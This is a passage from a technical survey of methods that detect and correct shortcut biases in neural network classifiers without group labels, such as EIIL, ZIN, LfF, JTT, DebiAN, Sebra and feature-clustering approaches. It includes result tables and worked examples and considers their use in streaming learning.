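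Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on image versions of their example. In CMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, shape is the core feature and colour is the shortcut. They also built MCOLOR, a counterpart with these roles reversed. In both test sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. They also tested LfF, the method from *Learning from Failure*, which trains a second network to focus on a biased network's mistakes.

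| Method | Environments given | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

The three methods without environments reached almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if they learned much the same thing from each. Each failed on one of the two test sets, and only IRM did well on both. EIIL, for example, discarded colour both times, which was right for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR.

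Creager and colleagues had already found this weakness by varying the share of wrong labels in CMNIST. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour, so standard training did well and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when its reference network was hand-coded to use only colour.

### The assumptions that fill the gap

A method that uses only inputs and labels therefore has to assume something about how shortcuts differ from core features. The theorem doesn't show that such assumptions are usually false. For example, a method might assume that shortcuts are easier to detect, and grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. But the training data can't confirm the assumption, and each common assumption is wrong in some cases.

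| Assumption about shortcuts | How a method uses it | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns them earlier | Treats whatever the network learns first as the shortcut | The core feature is the easier one, like colour in MCOLOR |
| They give a lower loss | Treats high-loss examples as bias-conflicting | Mislabelled or blurred images also have a high loss |
| They produce stronger activations | Suppresses the features that respond most strongly | A large, distinctive animal produces the strongest response |
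| They form separate clusters | Groups examples by their internal representations | The shortcut is weak, or the clusters follow pose or breed |
| They fail on a minority of examples | Treats the network's mistakes as bias-conflicting | A perfect shortcut causes no mistakes in training |

LfF relies on early learning, and DropTop on strong activations. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues use clusters, treating an example as part of a minority if its representation is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. This works only if the shortcut is strong enough, and the method leaves out any class in which one of the two groups is empty. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists both mistakes and clusters among the current ways to infer groups.

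How well a feature predicts the label does not reliably show whether it is a shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information features carry about the label. In a dataset of films labelled by genre, some features of appearance and surroundings carried more than several core features. In recordings of actors expressing emotions, core and shortcut features carried about the same amount.

Even a correct assumption may not be enough. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of images and a watermark matches it in 80%, independently of the background. A biased network will rely on the background, so splitting the data by its mistakes gives one group where the background matches and one where it doesn't. The watermark matches in 80% of both groups and therefore looks invariant. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022)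 proves that in such a case the best classifier under the invariance objective still uses the weaker shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a classifier that satisfies the invariance constraint can be free of the shortcut only if the inferred groups have the same class proportions. EIIL's groups on MultiNLI had very different proportions, and the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

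### What extra information is enough?

Lin and colleagues' positive result does not require a full record of environments. Their method, ZIN, uses a variable *Z* that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function ρ that assigns examples to environments from *Z* alone. Training adjusts ρ to maximize the invariance penalty, and adjusts the main network to find features that keep the penalty small.

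Let H(*Y* | *A*) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once *A* is known. *Z* must meet two conditions:

1. H(*Y* | *X*<sub>c</sub>, ρ(*Z*)) = H(*Y* | *X*<sub>c</sub>) for every ρ. Given the core features, *Z* provides no further information about the label.
2. For each shortcut feature *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>k</sup>, there is some ρ for which H(*Y* | *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>k</sup>) − H(*Y* | *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>k</sup>, ρ(*Z*)) ≥ *C* > 0. *Z* can divide the data in a way that changes how the shortcut relates to the label.

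Under some further assumptions, such as a sufficiently flexible classifier, these two conditions guarantee that ZIN finds the core features. ZIN fails if either condition is violated. The proofs cover choosing among given features and undoing linear mixtures of them, but not the nonlinear features of a deep network.

Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on simulated data spread over a map, where the shortcut's reliability changed along only one coordinate. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% with that coordinate as *Z* and 16.8% with the other, which breaks Condition 2. Using the inputs and labels as *Z* gave 58.9%. This breaks Condition 1, because an environment assignment that depends on the label can reveal the label. EIIL has the same flaw, since it can assign each training example to any environment.

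On CelebA faces, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the shortcut, ZIN's accuracy depended on how much auxiliary information it was given. Standard training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN also had 47.6% with one extra annotation as *Z*, but reached 67.3% with seven, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. IRM reached 75.0% when given the gender labels.

Condition 1 is hard to check because it refers to core features that nobody has identified. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a test that doesn't require knowing them. Condition 1 holds if *Z* is statistically independent of the label, provided that independences in the data reflect the causal structure rather than coincidence. The paper's method, TIVA, searches the inputs for such a variable, so it needs no outside information. This doesn't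 contradict Lin and colleagues' theorem, because TIVA adds an assumption about causes and needs an input feature that is unrelated to the label but related to the shortcuts. The shape and colour example has no such feature.

Later theory has mostly reinforced Condition 2. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, showed in a linear model that even known environments are useless if the shortcut relates to the label identically in all of them. In a version of the model where the environments do differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

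*k*(*d* − *k*) / (|E| γ²)

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data, *k* the number that are core, |E| the number of environments and γ the size of the difference between them. Halving the difference quadruples the data required. They also proved, under an assumption about which problems are computationally hard, that in some cases an exhaustive search could find the core features but no fast algorithm could.

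Two different environments may not be enough. In small simulations from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features both looked invariant across two environments, and a third environment ruled one out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that shortcuts cannot compensate exactly for a missing core feature.

### Time of arrival as auxiliary information

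A stream preserves the order in which examples arrived, but a shuffled dataset loses it unless each example has a timestamp. Lin and colleagues tested time as *Z* on simulated data. The shortcut matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second, while the core feature matched it 90% of the time throughout. In the worst test environment, standard training reached 57.3% accuracy and ZIN reached 85.4%, almost the same as the 85.5% IRM reached when given the true halves.

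The two conditions seem to imply that an unknown bias can be identified from a data stream even when it can't be identified from a shuffled copy of the same data. ZIN did not test this with a streaming learner, since it trained on the whole simulated dataset for 4,000 passes. Time would meet Condition 1 if the mix of classes stayed constant, because it would then be independent of the label. It would meet Condition 2 if the shortcuts changed over time, for instance if cows stood mostly on grass in spring and mostly on bare ground in autumn.

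Many continual-learning benchmarks violate the first of these requirements because new classes arrive with each task. If cows and camels come first and horses later, an example's arrival time is highly informative about its label, and Condition 1 fails wherever the core features don't fully determine the label. The learner could compare examples only with others from the same task, but this would help only if the shortcut changed during that task.

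Each moment of a stream also provides very little data. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divided CMNIST's 50,000 images among 1,024 environments, about 49 images each. IRM's test accuracy fell to 50.4%, about the level of guessing, while the paper's method, CIL, reached 67.2%. CIL predicts an image's time from the network's features, with and without the label, and penalises features for which the label improves the prediction. This lets it use all the examples of a class at once instead of the few from each moment.

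A streaming learner would not have all those examples. It could pool neighbouring batches, as *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024) does, by assuming that adjacent moments share an environment, but it would still have to compare new data with old. Suppose the share of cows on grass falls from 95% to 80%. The small replay buffer described earlier could hold only five cows. A random sample of five would all be on grass 77% of the time before the change and 33% after it, so the buffer would often not reveal the change.

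## How can a model's own mistakes reveal the bias?

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them misclassifies cows on sand, so its mistakes point to the bias-conflicting images without anyone labelling them. This assumes that networks learn shortcuts earlier and more easily than core features.

### Easy features come first

Nam and colleagues tested this assumption by swapping the shortcut and the core feature. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to name the colour scored almost 100% after either kind of training. The correlation was just as strong, but it did no harm when the shortcut was the digit, which is harder to learn than colour.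 Results were similar on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which adds effects such as fog or pixelation to CIFAR-10 images. The bias cut accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% when the task was to name the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% when it was to name the effect.

The difference was also visible during training. When the shortcut was easier to learn, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first, and began to fall only once the bias-aligned loss was near zero. When the core feature was easier to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

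LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network learns the shortcut first in one artificial problem. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

*y* = −*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

The label is +1 if the first two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, differ and −1 if they are the same. This function, called exclusive-or (XOR), is the core feature. The third number, *x*<sub>3</sub>, is the shortcut and equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of bias-conflicting examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Neither *x*<sub>1</sub> nor *x*<sub>2</sub> predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them, whereas *x*<sub>3</sub> predicts the label by itself.

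The network has two layers, which learn at the same time. It trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a fresh batch of examples at each step, so it never uses an example twice. The proof assumes small initial weights, large batches and a λ that shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. Under these conditions, after roughly log(*d*)/η steps, where η is the step size, the network almost certainly reaches

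- an accuracy of at least 1 − *d*<sup>−C</sup> on bias-aligned examples
- an accuracy of at most *d*<sup>−C</sup> on bias-conflicting examples

for some constant *C*. When *d* is large, the network therefore predicts almost entirely from the shortcut. Earlier work had shown that about as many steps are enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

The proof tracks how strongly each neuron responds to the shortcut, *w*<sub>sp</sub>, and to the core feature, *w*<sub>sig</sub>. If θ is the size of the initial weights, then early in training, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two grow at each step by about

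- η(|*w*<sub>sp</sub>| + θ) for the shortcut
- at most η(|*w*<sub>sig</sub>| + θ/√*d*) for the core feature

Both weights compound at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial boost. Later, the shortcut also holds the core feature back, because an example contributes less to training as the network becomes more confident about it. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify the bias-aligned examples confidently, they contribute almost nothing to learning XOR, and the bias-conflicting examples are too few to make up for them.

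The proof does not cover a fixed fraction λ of bias-conflicting examples, such as 5%. In simulations with larger values of λ, some neurons eventually learned XOR, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when λ is 5% and 0.09 when λ is 1%, so the core feature takes about three times as long to catch up at 1%.

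Mistakes therefore identify the bias-conflicting examples only in the period after the network has learned the shortcut but before it has learned the core feature or the individual exceptions.

### Learning from Failure

LfF, the method that Nam and colleagues built on these observations, trains two networks at once. The first is meant to be as biased as possible, and its mistakes determine which examples the second should concentrate on. For each batch, the algorithm

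1. updates the biased network with a loss that favours easy examples;
2. compares the two networks' losses to give each example a weight;
3. updates the debiased network with the weighted loss.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, CE = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The biased network instead uses generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − *p*<sup>q</sup>)/*q*

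The constant *q* lies between 0 and 1, and LfF sets it to 0.7. As *q* approaches zero, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy. Differentiating with respect to the network's weights θ gives

∂GCE/∂θ = −*p*<sup>q−1</sup> ∂*p*/∂θ = *p*<sup>q</sup> ∂CE/∂θ

Each example's gradient is thus the ordinary one multiplied by *p*<sup>q</sup>, which is small when the network gets the example wrong. Suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.01 for a cow on sand. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.1 for the first image and 0.99 for the second, so the cow on sand has about ten times as much influence. Multiplying by *p*<sup>0.7</sup> changes these values to 0.093 and 0.039, which gives the cow on grass more than twice as much influence as the cow on sand. The biased network therefore learns little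 from the exceptions and keeps relying on the background.

The weight of an example in the debiased network's training is

*W* = CE<sub>biased</sub> / (CE<sub>biased</sub> + CE<sub>debiased</sub>)

For illustration, suppose the two networks give these probabilities some way into training:

| | Cow on grass (bias-aligned) | Cow on sand (bias-conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network's probability for "cow" | 0.98 | 0.05 |
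| Biased network's loss | 0.020 | 2.996 |
| Debiased network's probability for "cow" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Debiased network's loss | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| Weight *W* | 0.08 | 0.77 |

If all the cow and camel images in the earlier example had these weights, the 50 bias-conflicting ones would carry about 33% of the total weight instead of 5%.

The next table gives LfF's accuracy on test images where the shortcut is unrelated to the class.

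| Bias-aligned share of training images | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

Most of LfF's gain depends on generalised cross-entropy. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, LfF's accuracy on Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, slightly below standard training. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns something about the digits as well as the colours. It classified about half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, so its loss did not separate them well from the rest.

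### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped the special loss and the parallel training. Their method, JTT, first trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples it misclassifies in an error set *E*. It then trains a new network from the start, counting each example in *E* λ<sub>up</sub> times:

λ<sub>up</sub> Σ<sub>(x,y)∈E</sub> ℓ(*x*, *y*) + Σ<sub>(x,y)∉E</sub> ℓ(*x*, *y*)

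If the first network used only the background to tell cows from camels, *E* would contain exactly the 50 bias-conflicting images. Setting λ<sub>up</sub> to 19 would then give all four groups equal weight, since 25 × 19 = 475.

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with LfF and with CVaR DRO, which gives extra weight to the examples that currently have the highest loss. They tuned every method on validation data with group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

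| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4 points lower than standard training's on Waterbirds and 7.6 points lower on CelebA.

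The error sets separated out the bias-conflicting examples much less cleanly than in the cow example. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. More than half of the set were waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT's gain on Waterbirds comes partly from correcting class imbalance.

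The length of the first network's training also matters. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when that network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and did worse with fewer or more. A network that trains too long fits the whole training set, which leaves the error set empty. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof suggests that training can also be too short, because a network that hasn't yet learned the shortcut makes mistakes unrelated to it.

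The error set also had to stay fixed for a long time. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the new network's mistakes every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 passes. CVaR DRO changes its selection constantly, and the share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples varied between 1% and 10%.

JTT does not always beat LfF. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) compared them on medical images, 99% of which were bias-aligned. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 4.9% with standard training, 19.5% with JTT and 64.4% with LfF. But LfF was less accurate than JTT on bias-aligned images, at 77.5% compared with 97.0%.

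### A committee of biased networks

Both methods depend on the mistakes of a single biased network, which can vary between training runs. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) found that on CelebA, the share of bias-conflicting images among a network's mistakes changed a lot with the learning rate and varied by up to 4 percentage points between random starting weights.

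Their method, LWBC, uses 30 or 40 small classifiers instead. Each trains on its own random subset of the data. Since bias-aligned images dominate almost any such subset, most of the classifiers turn out biased, but in slightly different ways. If *k* of the *m* classifiers get an image right, its weight in the main classifier's training is

*w* = 1/(*k*/*m* + 0.02)

An image that every classifier gets right has a weight of 0.98. The weight rises to 1.9 if half get it right, 8.3 if a tenth do, and 50 if none do.

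Each committee member also learns from the main classifier by training to match its outputs on images outside the member's own subset. As the main classifier improves on some bias-conflicting images, the committee does too, and the weights of those images fall. The remaining weight goes to images that are still difficult.

All the classifiers share a feature extractor that learned from the images without class labels and then stays fixed. To separate the effects, Kim, Hwang and colleagues added one component at a time on CelebA:

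| Components | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label-free features and standard training | 38.5% |
| With one biased classifier, as in JTT | 64.1% |
| With a committee | 81.3% |
| With a committee that learns from the main classifier | 85.5% |

The committee outperformed a single classifier by 17 points. The results on CelebA still varied noticeably between runs, which Kim, Hwang and colleagues attribute to the random subsets.

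### Searching for groups that the classifier treats unequally

In LfF, the biased network learns from the data without regard to the debiased network's current mistakes. DebiAN, which Li and colleagues used to find the hair-area bias, replaces the biased network with a discoverer, a second network that examines the classifier directly. The discoverer divides the images of one class into two groups so that the classifier's performance differs as much as possible between them.

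Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the classifier's probability for the correct class on image *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the first group. The classifier's average probability in each group is

*P*<sub>+</sub> = Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *b*<sub>i</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub> = Σ (1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>)*p*<sub>i</sub> / Σ (1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>)

and the discoverer minimises −log |*P*<sub>+</sub> − *P*<sub>−</sub>|. Suppose the classifier gives "cow" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for two cows on grass, and 0.20 and 0.10 for two cows on sand. Dividing them by background gives averages of 0.925 and 0.15 and a loss of 0.25. If one cow on each background faces left, dividing them by direction might give averages of 0.575 and 0.50 and a loss of 2.6. The discoverer would learn to divide by background.

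A second term penalises very unequal groups, because the discoverer could otherwise put every image into one group. Li and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the true groups are usually unequal too. The classifier then trains with each image weighted by 1 plus the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the group the classifier does worse on. This is gentler than JTT or LWBC, since no image can count more than twice as much as another. The two networks train in turns, so the discoverer can find a new bias after the classifier has stopped relying on an old one.

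Li and colleagues tested this on Multi-Color MNIST, in which each digit has a background with one colour on the left and another on the right. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%.

| Left colour | Right colour | Standard training | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
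| Conflicts | Matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Average | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

LfF did worse than standard training because it exchanged one shortcut for another. Its biased network learned only the left colour, so LfF gave high weights to images where the left colour conflicted with the digit. The right colour still matched the digit in most of these images, and the debiased network learned to rely on it. DebiAN found both colours early in training, but it was still right only 16% of the time when both pointed to the wrong digit. If the two colours varied independently, both would have conflicted with the digit in only about 0.05% of the training images.

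On CelebA's hair-colour task, Li and colleagues chose when to stop training without bias labels. Worst-group accuracy was 37.9% with standard training, 43.3% with LfF and 52.9% with DebiAN. JTT and LWBC reported much larger gains, but they used bias labels for tuning. When Li and colleagues trained networks on one collection of indoor and outdoor scenes and tested them on another, LfF lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 71.1%, while DebiAN scored 80.0%.

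### Ranking examples by when the network learns them

The methods so far sort examples into two groups or weight them by current mistakes. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks all the examples of a class from most to least affected by shortcuts. Suppose cows usually appear on grass in daylight, and camels in deserts at night. A network first learns to tell them apart by background. If the training algorithm then removes the images the network has learned, the background no longer helps with the remaining ones, and the network may turn to the lighting next. It has to use the animal itself only after the images with helpful lighting are gone too.

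In each pass, Sebra

1. removes every image whose correct class has a probability *p* above a fixed threshold, and adds it to the ranking;
2. gives each remaining image a weight of *p*<sup>1/β</sup>, where β is a positive constant, so that the easier ones have more influence;
3. trains the network on the weighted images.

A second stage uses the ranking to train the final network. For two images of the same class, it makes the network's internal representations more similar if the images have different ranks, and less similar if the images have the same rank. Images with different ranks are less likely to share a shortcut, so what they have in common is more likely to be the core feature.

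Kappiyath and colleagues checked the ranking on UrbanCars, where the class is car type and the two shortcuts are the background and a second object in the scene. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking images by when standard training learned them gave a τ of only 0.12. Removing learned images raised this to 0.79, and the weights raised it to 0.85. Early learning is therefore a weak guide when several features compete, unless the algorithm removes learned examples during training.

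They then compared worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars and on a CelebA task where the class is smiling and the shortcuts are age and gender. As in the JTT comparison, they had a small labelled validation set for tuning.

| Method | UrbanCars | CelebA (smiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.2% | 36.0% |
| LfF | 35.6% | 35.5% |
| JTT | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| DebiAN | 30.1% | 41.1% |
| Sebra | 73.8% | 65.3% |
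| Group DRO, with bias labels | 75.7% | 37.9% |

When the data contained two shortcuts, the older methods barely improved on standard training, while Sebra came close to Group DRO on UrbanCars. The CelebA result is harder to interpret because Group DRO scored 37.9% despite having the bias labels, which suggests that it was not working properly in that test. On MultiNLI, Sebra's worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for standard training and 69.1% for JTT. Sebra lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% on UrbanCars data that resembled the training set.

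### When mistakes do not reveal the bias

If a shortcut predicts every training label correctly, a model that relies on it makes no training mistakes that could reveal the bias. Jung, Shim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of reducing the number of bias-conflicting images toward zero in *Fighting Fire with Fire*.

| Training set | Standard training | LfF | CDvG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% bias-conflicting | 39.1% | 66.5% | 95.7% |
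| Colored MNIST, none | 12.5% | 13.2% | 96.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% bias-conflicting | 20.9% | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, none | 16.1% | 15.9% | 28.4% |

With no bias-conflicting images, LfF was no better than standard training. Making just 0.5% of the training images bias-conflicting raised LfF's accuracy on the digits by over 50 points. In a dataset the size of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, that is 300 images.

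Jung and colleagues' method, CDvG, creates the missing images by training a generative network to turn an image of one class into another class. Because this network also learns the easy feature first, it changes a digit's colour and mostly leaves its shape alone. CDvG then trains the classifier to give the original and the recoloured digit the same label and similar representations. The method doesn't need bias-conflicting examples, but it still assumes that the shortcut is the easier feature. If colour were the core feature and shape the shortcut, the same procedure would teach the classifier to ignore colour.

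Very small datasets cause a related problem, since even a normal share of exceptions is only a few images. BAR, a set of photographs of six actions such as climbing and diving, has 1,941 training images. Kim, Hwang and colleagues set aside a tenth of them and made 1% of the rest bias-conflicting, which is about 17 images, or three per action. A network can quickly memorise so few images, after which their loss no longer stands out. On this version of BAR, accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 35.3% with standard training and 48.2% with LfF. Standard training on the label-free features reached 60.9%, and using the committee added only 1.2 points. Better features helped far more here than information from mistakes, though some of that benefit may have come from ImageNet, on which the feature extractor was first trained.

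The gains on BAR also depend heavily on the baseline. Nam and colleagues reported 51.9% for standard training and 63.0% for LfF, while Kappiyath and colleagues reported 68.0% and 68.3%. DebiAN's score of 69.9% is 18 points above the first standard-training result but only 1.9 points above the second.

Mislabelled images can look just like bias-conflicting ones. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 cows and camels have the wrong label, regardless of background. The background-only classifier would then disagree with the label on about 95 images. About half of these would be correctly labelled bias-conflicting images, and the rest would be mislabelled bias-aligned ones. JTT would give both groups the same extra weight and so train the final network repeatedly on false labels. Nam and colleagues note that the losses behave alike too, because networks also fit random labels late in training. LfF's loss, generalised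 cross-entropy, comes from a 2018 paper on noisy labels and was designed to keep networks from fitting wrong labels. It works in LfF because bias-conflicting examples are hard to fit in the same way.

DebiAN may be less vulnerable to random label errors, because its discoverer has to divide images by their content and mislabelled images have no visible feature in common. But a large discoverer could still memorise which images are mislabelled, and Li and colleagues did not test this.

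Finally, the shortcut may be no easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues varied the strength of the corruptions in a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. LfF improved accuracy by 20.6 points with the strongest corruptions and by 14.9 with the faintest. In UrbanCars, standard training learned the second object in the scene and the type of car at about the same time, so the order of learning did not distinguish them. If the core feature is clearly easier, the biased network learns that instead, and its mistakes then steer the second network away from the core feature. This probably explains why LfF scored below standard training on MCOLOR, where colour was the core feature.

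### What carries over to a stream

A network can learn the shortcut first without repeated passes over its data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network does so using each example only once, though on one unchanging task and with very large batches. The procedures that use this early learning to debias a network are harder to transfer.

| Method | Additional networks during training | Where it relies on returning to the data |
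|---|---|---|
| LfF | One biased network | Averages each example's loss over 50 to 200 passes |
| JTT | One first network, then discarded | Finds the mistakes first, then trains again on the whole dataset |
| LWBC | 30 or 40 small classifiers | Learns features from the whole dataset before training the classifiers |
| DebiAN | One discoverer | Alternates between the two networks over many passes |
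| Sebra | One ranking network | Ranks each example by the pass in which the network learned it |

JTT and Sebra could not run on streaming data without major changes. JTT identifies its error set only after the first network finishes training, and by then a streaming learner would have discarded most of the images in that set. Sebra's ranking is meaningless with only one pass over the data. Some continual-learning methods instead keep a few of the mistakes available by storing high-loss examples in the replay buffer.

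LfF and DebiAN update both of their networks on each batch, so they could run in a single pass with roughly twice the computation. LfF's weights would be less reliable, though, because its two networks have similar losses on every image at the start of training, which puts all the weights close to one half. Offline training revisits the same images after the networks have diverged. In a single pass, the first images would never get useful weights, and each image would have only one loss value to average. LWBC's classifiers are small enough to add little computation, but its feature extractor would have to be trained on other data.

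A streaming learner could also give extra weight to the highest losses in each batch, as CVaR DRO does. This needs neither a second network nor a second pass, but it was the weakest of the three debiasing methods on three of the four datasets in Liu and colleagues' tests. It would probably do worse with small batches, because whenever a batch contained no bias-conflicting image, the extra weight would go to a bias-aligned one.

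New classes make a high loss harder to interpret. When images of horses first appear, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, whatever the background, so a rule based on mistakes alone would give extra weight to every horse image. LfF compares the losses of two networks. Both losses would be high on these images, so LfF would give them weights near one half. The weights would only become informative once the biased network had learned the shortcut for horses, and by then many of the images would no longer be available.

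## How can a model's internal representations reveal the bias?

A network that relies on the background must encode it in its features (the values that enter its last layer), so the features of cows on sand should be separate from those of cows on grass. Several methods look for such separations within a class. Features can also help distinguish a shared shortcut from scattered label errors, because they show which images the network represents similarly, whereas mistakes show only which images are hard for it.

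### Clusters within one class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why clustering a network's features should work. The last layer receives only the features, so if two kinds of cow had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. If it is less accurate on one kind, their features must be separable to some degree, and a larger gap in accuracy implies a clearer separation. In a network that classified skin lesions, for example, images of benign lesions that included a brightly coloured patch had features separate from those of other benign lesions, although the labels did not mention patches.

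The GEORGE method trains a network in the standard way, clusters the features of each class, and then trains a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. On four image datasets, it reduced the worst group's error rate by 22% on average, compared with 51% for Group DRO with the true groups. Common clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and those were often the groups on which the network did worst. GEORGE therefore divides the data more finely to find them and filters out clusters that look like artefacts.

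Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster within each class, but replace Group DRO with a simple weight. In their method, BPA, every example in cluster *k* gets the weight

ω<sub>k</sub> = *L*<sub>k</sub>/*N*<sub>k</sub>

where *L*<sub>k</sub> is the cluster's average loss and *N*<sub>k</sub> its size. Take the 500 cows from the earlier example, with a loss of 0.1 on grass and 2.0 on sand, and compare two ways of clustering them:

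| Cluster | Images | Average loss | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 475 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| On sand | 25 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Facing left | 250 | 0.195 | 0.0008 | 0.195 |
| Facing right | 250 | 0.195 | 0.0008 | 0.195 |

If the clusters follow the background, each cow on sand counts 380 times as much as a cow on grass. A cluster's total weight equals its average loss, so once the network does equally well on both backgrounds, the two clusters have equal influence regardless of size. If the clusters instead follow the direction the cow faces, every image has the same weight and the bias remains.

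On CelebA's hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy was 41.0% with standard training, 82.5% with BPA and 87.9% with Group DRO. Across 22 CelebA tasks with gender as the shortcut, it averaged 39.9% with standard training, 69.8% with BPA and 69.7% with Group DRO.

### Neutralising the difference between two groups

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues use a more specific rule than general clustering. Their method, NSF, freezes a trained network except for its last layer and then works in four steps:

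1. **Identify.** Compute the average features of each class, called its centroid. An example belongs to the minority if another class's centroid is closer than its own.
2. **Neutralise.** Average the features of the minority and of the majority separately, then take the midpoint.
3. **Eliminate.** Learn one scale and one offset per feature that move all the examples of a class towards its midpoint.
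4. **Update.** Train a new last layer on the transformed features, drawing equally from the two groups.

Suppose the network has two features. The first is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the second is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. If 95% of cows are on grass and 95% of camels are on sand, the cow centroid is (1, 1.8) and the camel centroid is (−1, −1.8). A cow on sand lies at (1, −2). Its squared distance is 14.44 from the cow centroid and 4.04 from the camel centroid, so NSF puts it in the minority. The midpoint between the two groups of cows is (1, 0), where the background feature is zero. To move all cows to (1, 0) and all camels to (−1, 0), the transformation has to multiply the background feature by zero and leave the animal feature unchanged.

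Li and colleagues prove that the rule separates the two groups perfectly in a two-class model of this kind, even with added noise features, if

*B*²(2ρ − 1) > 1

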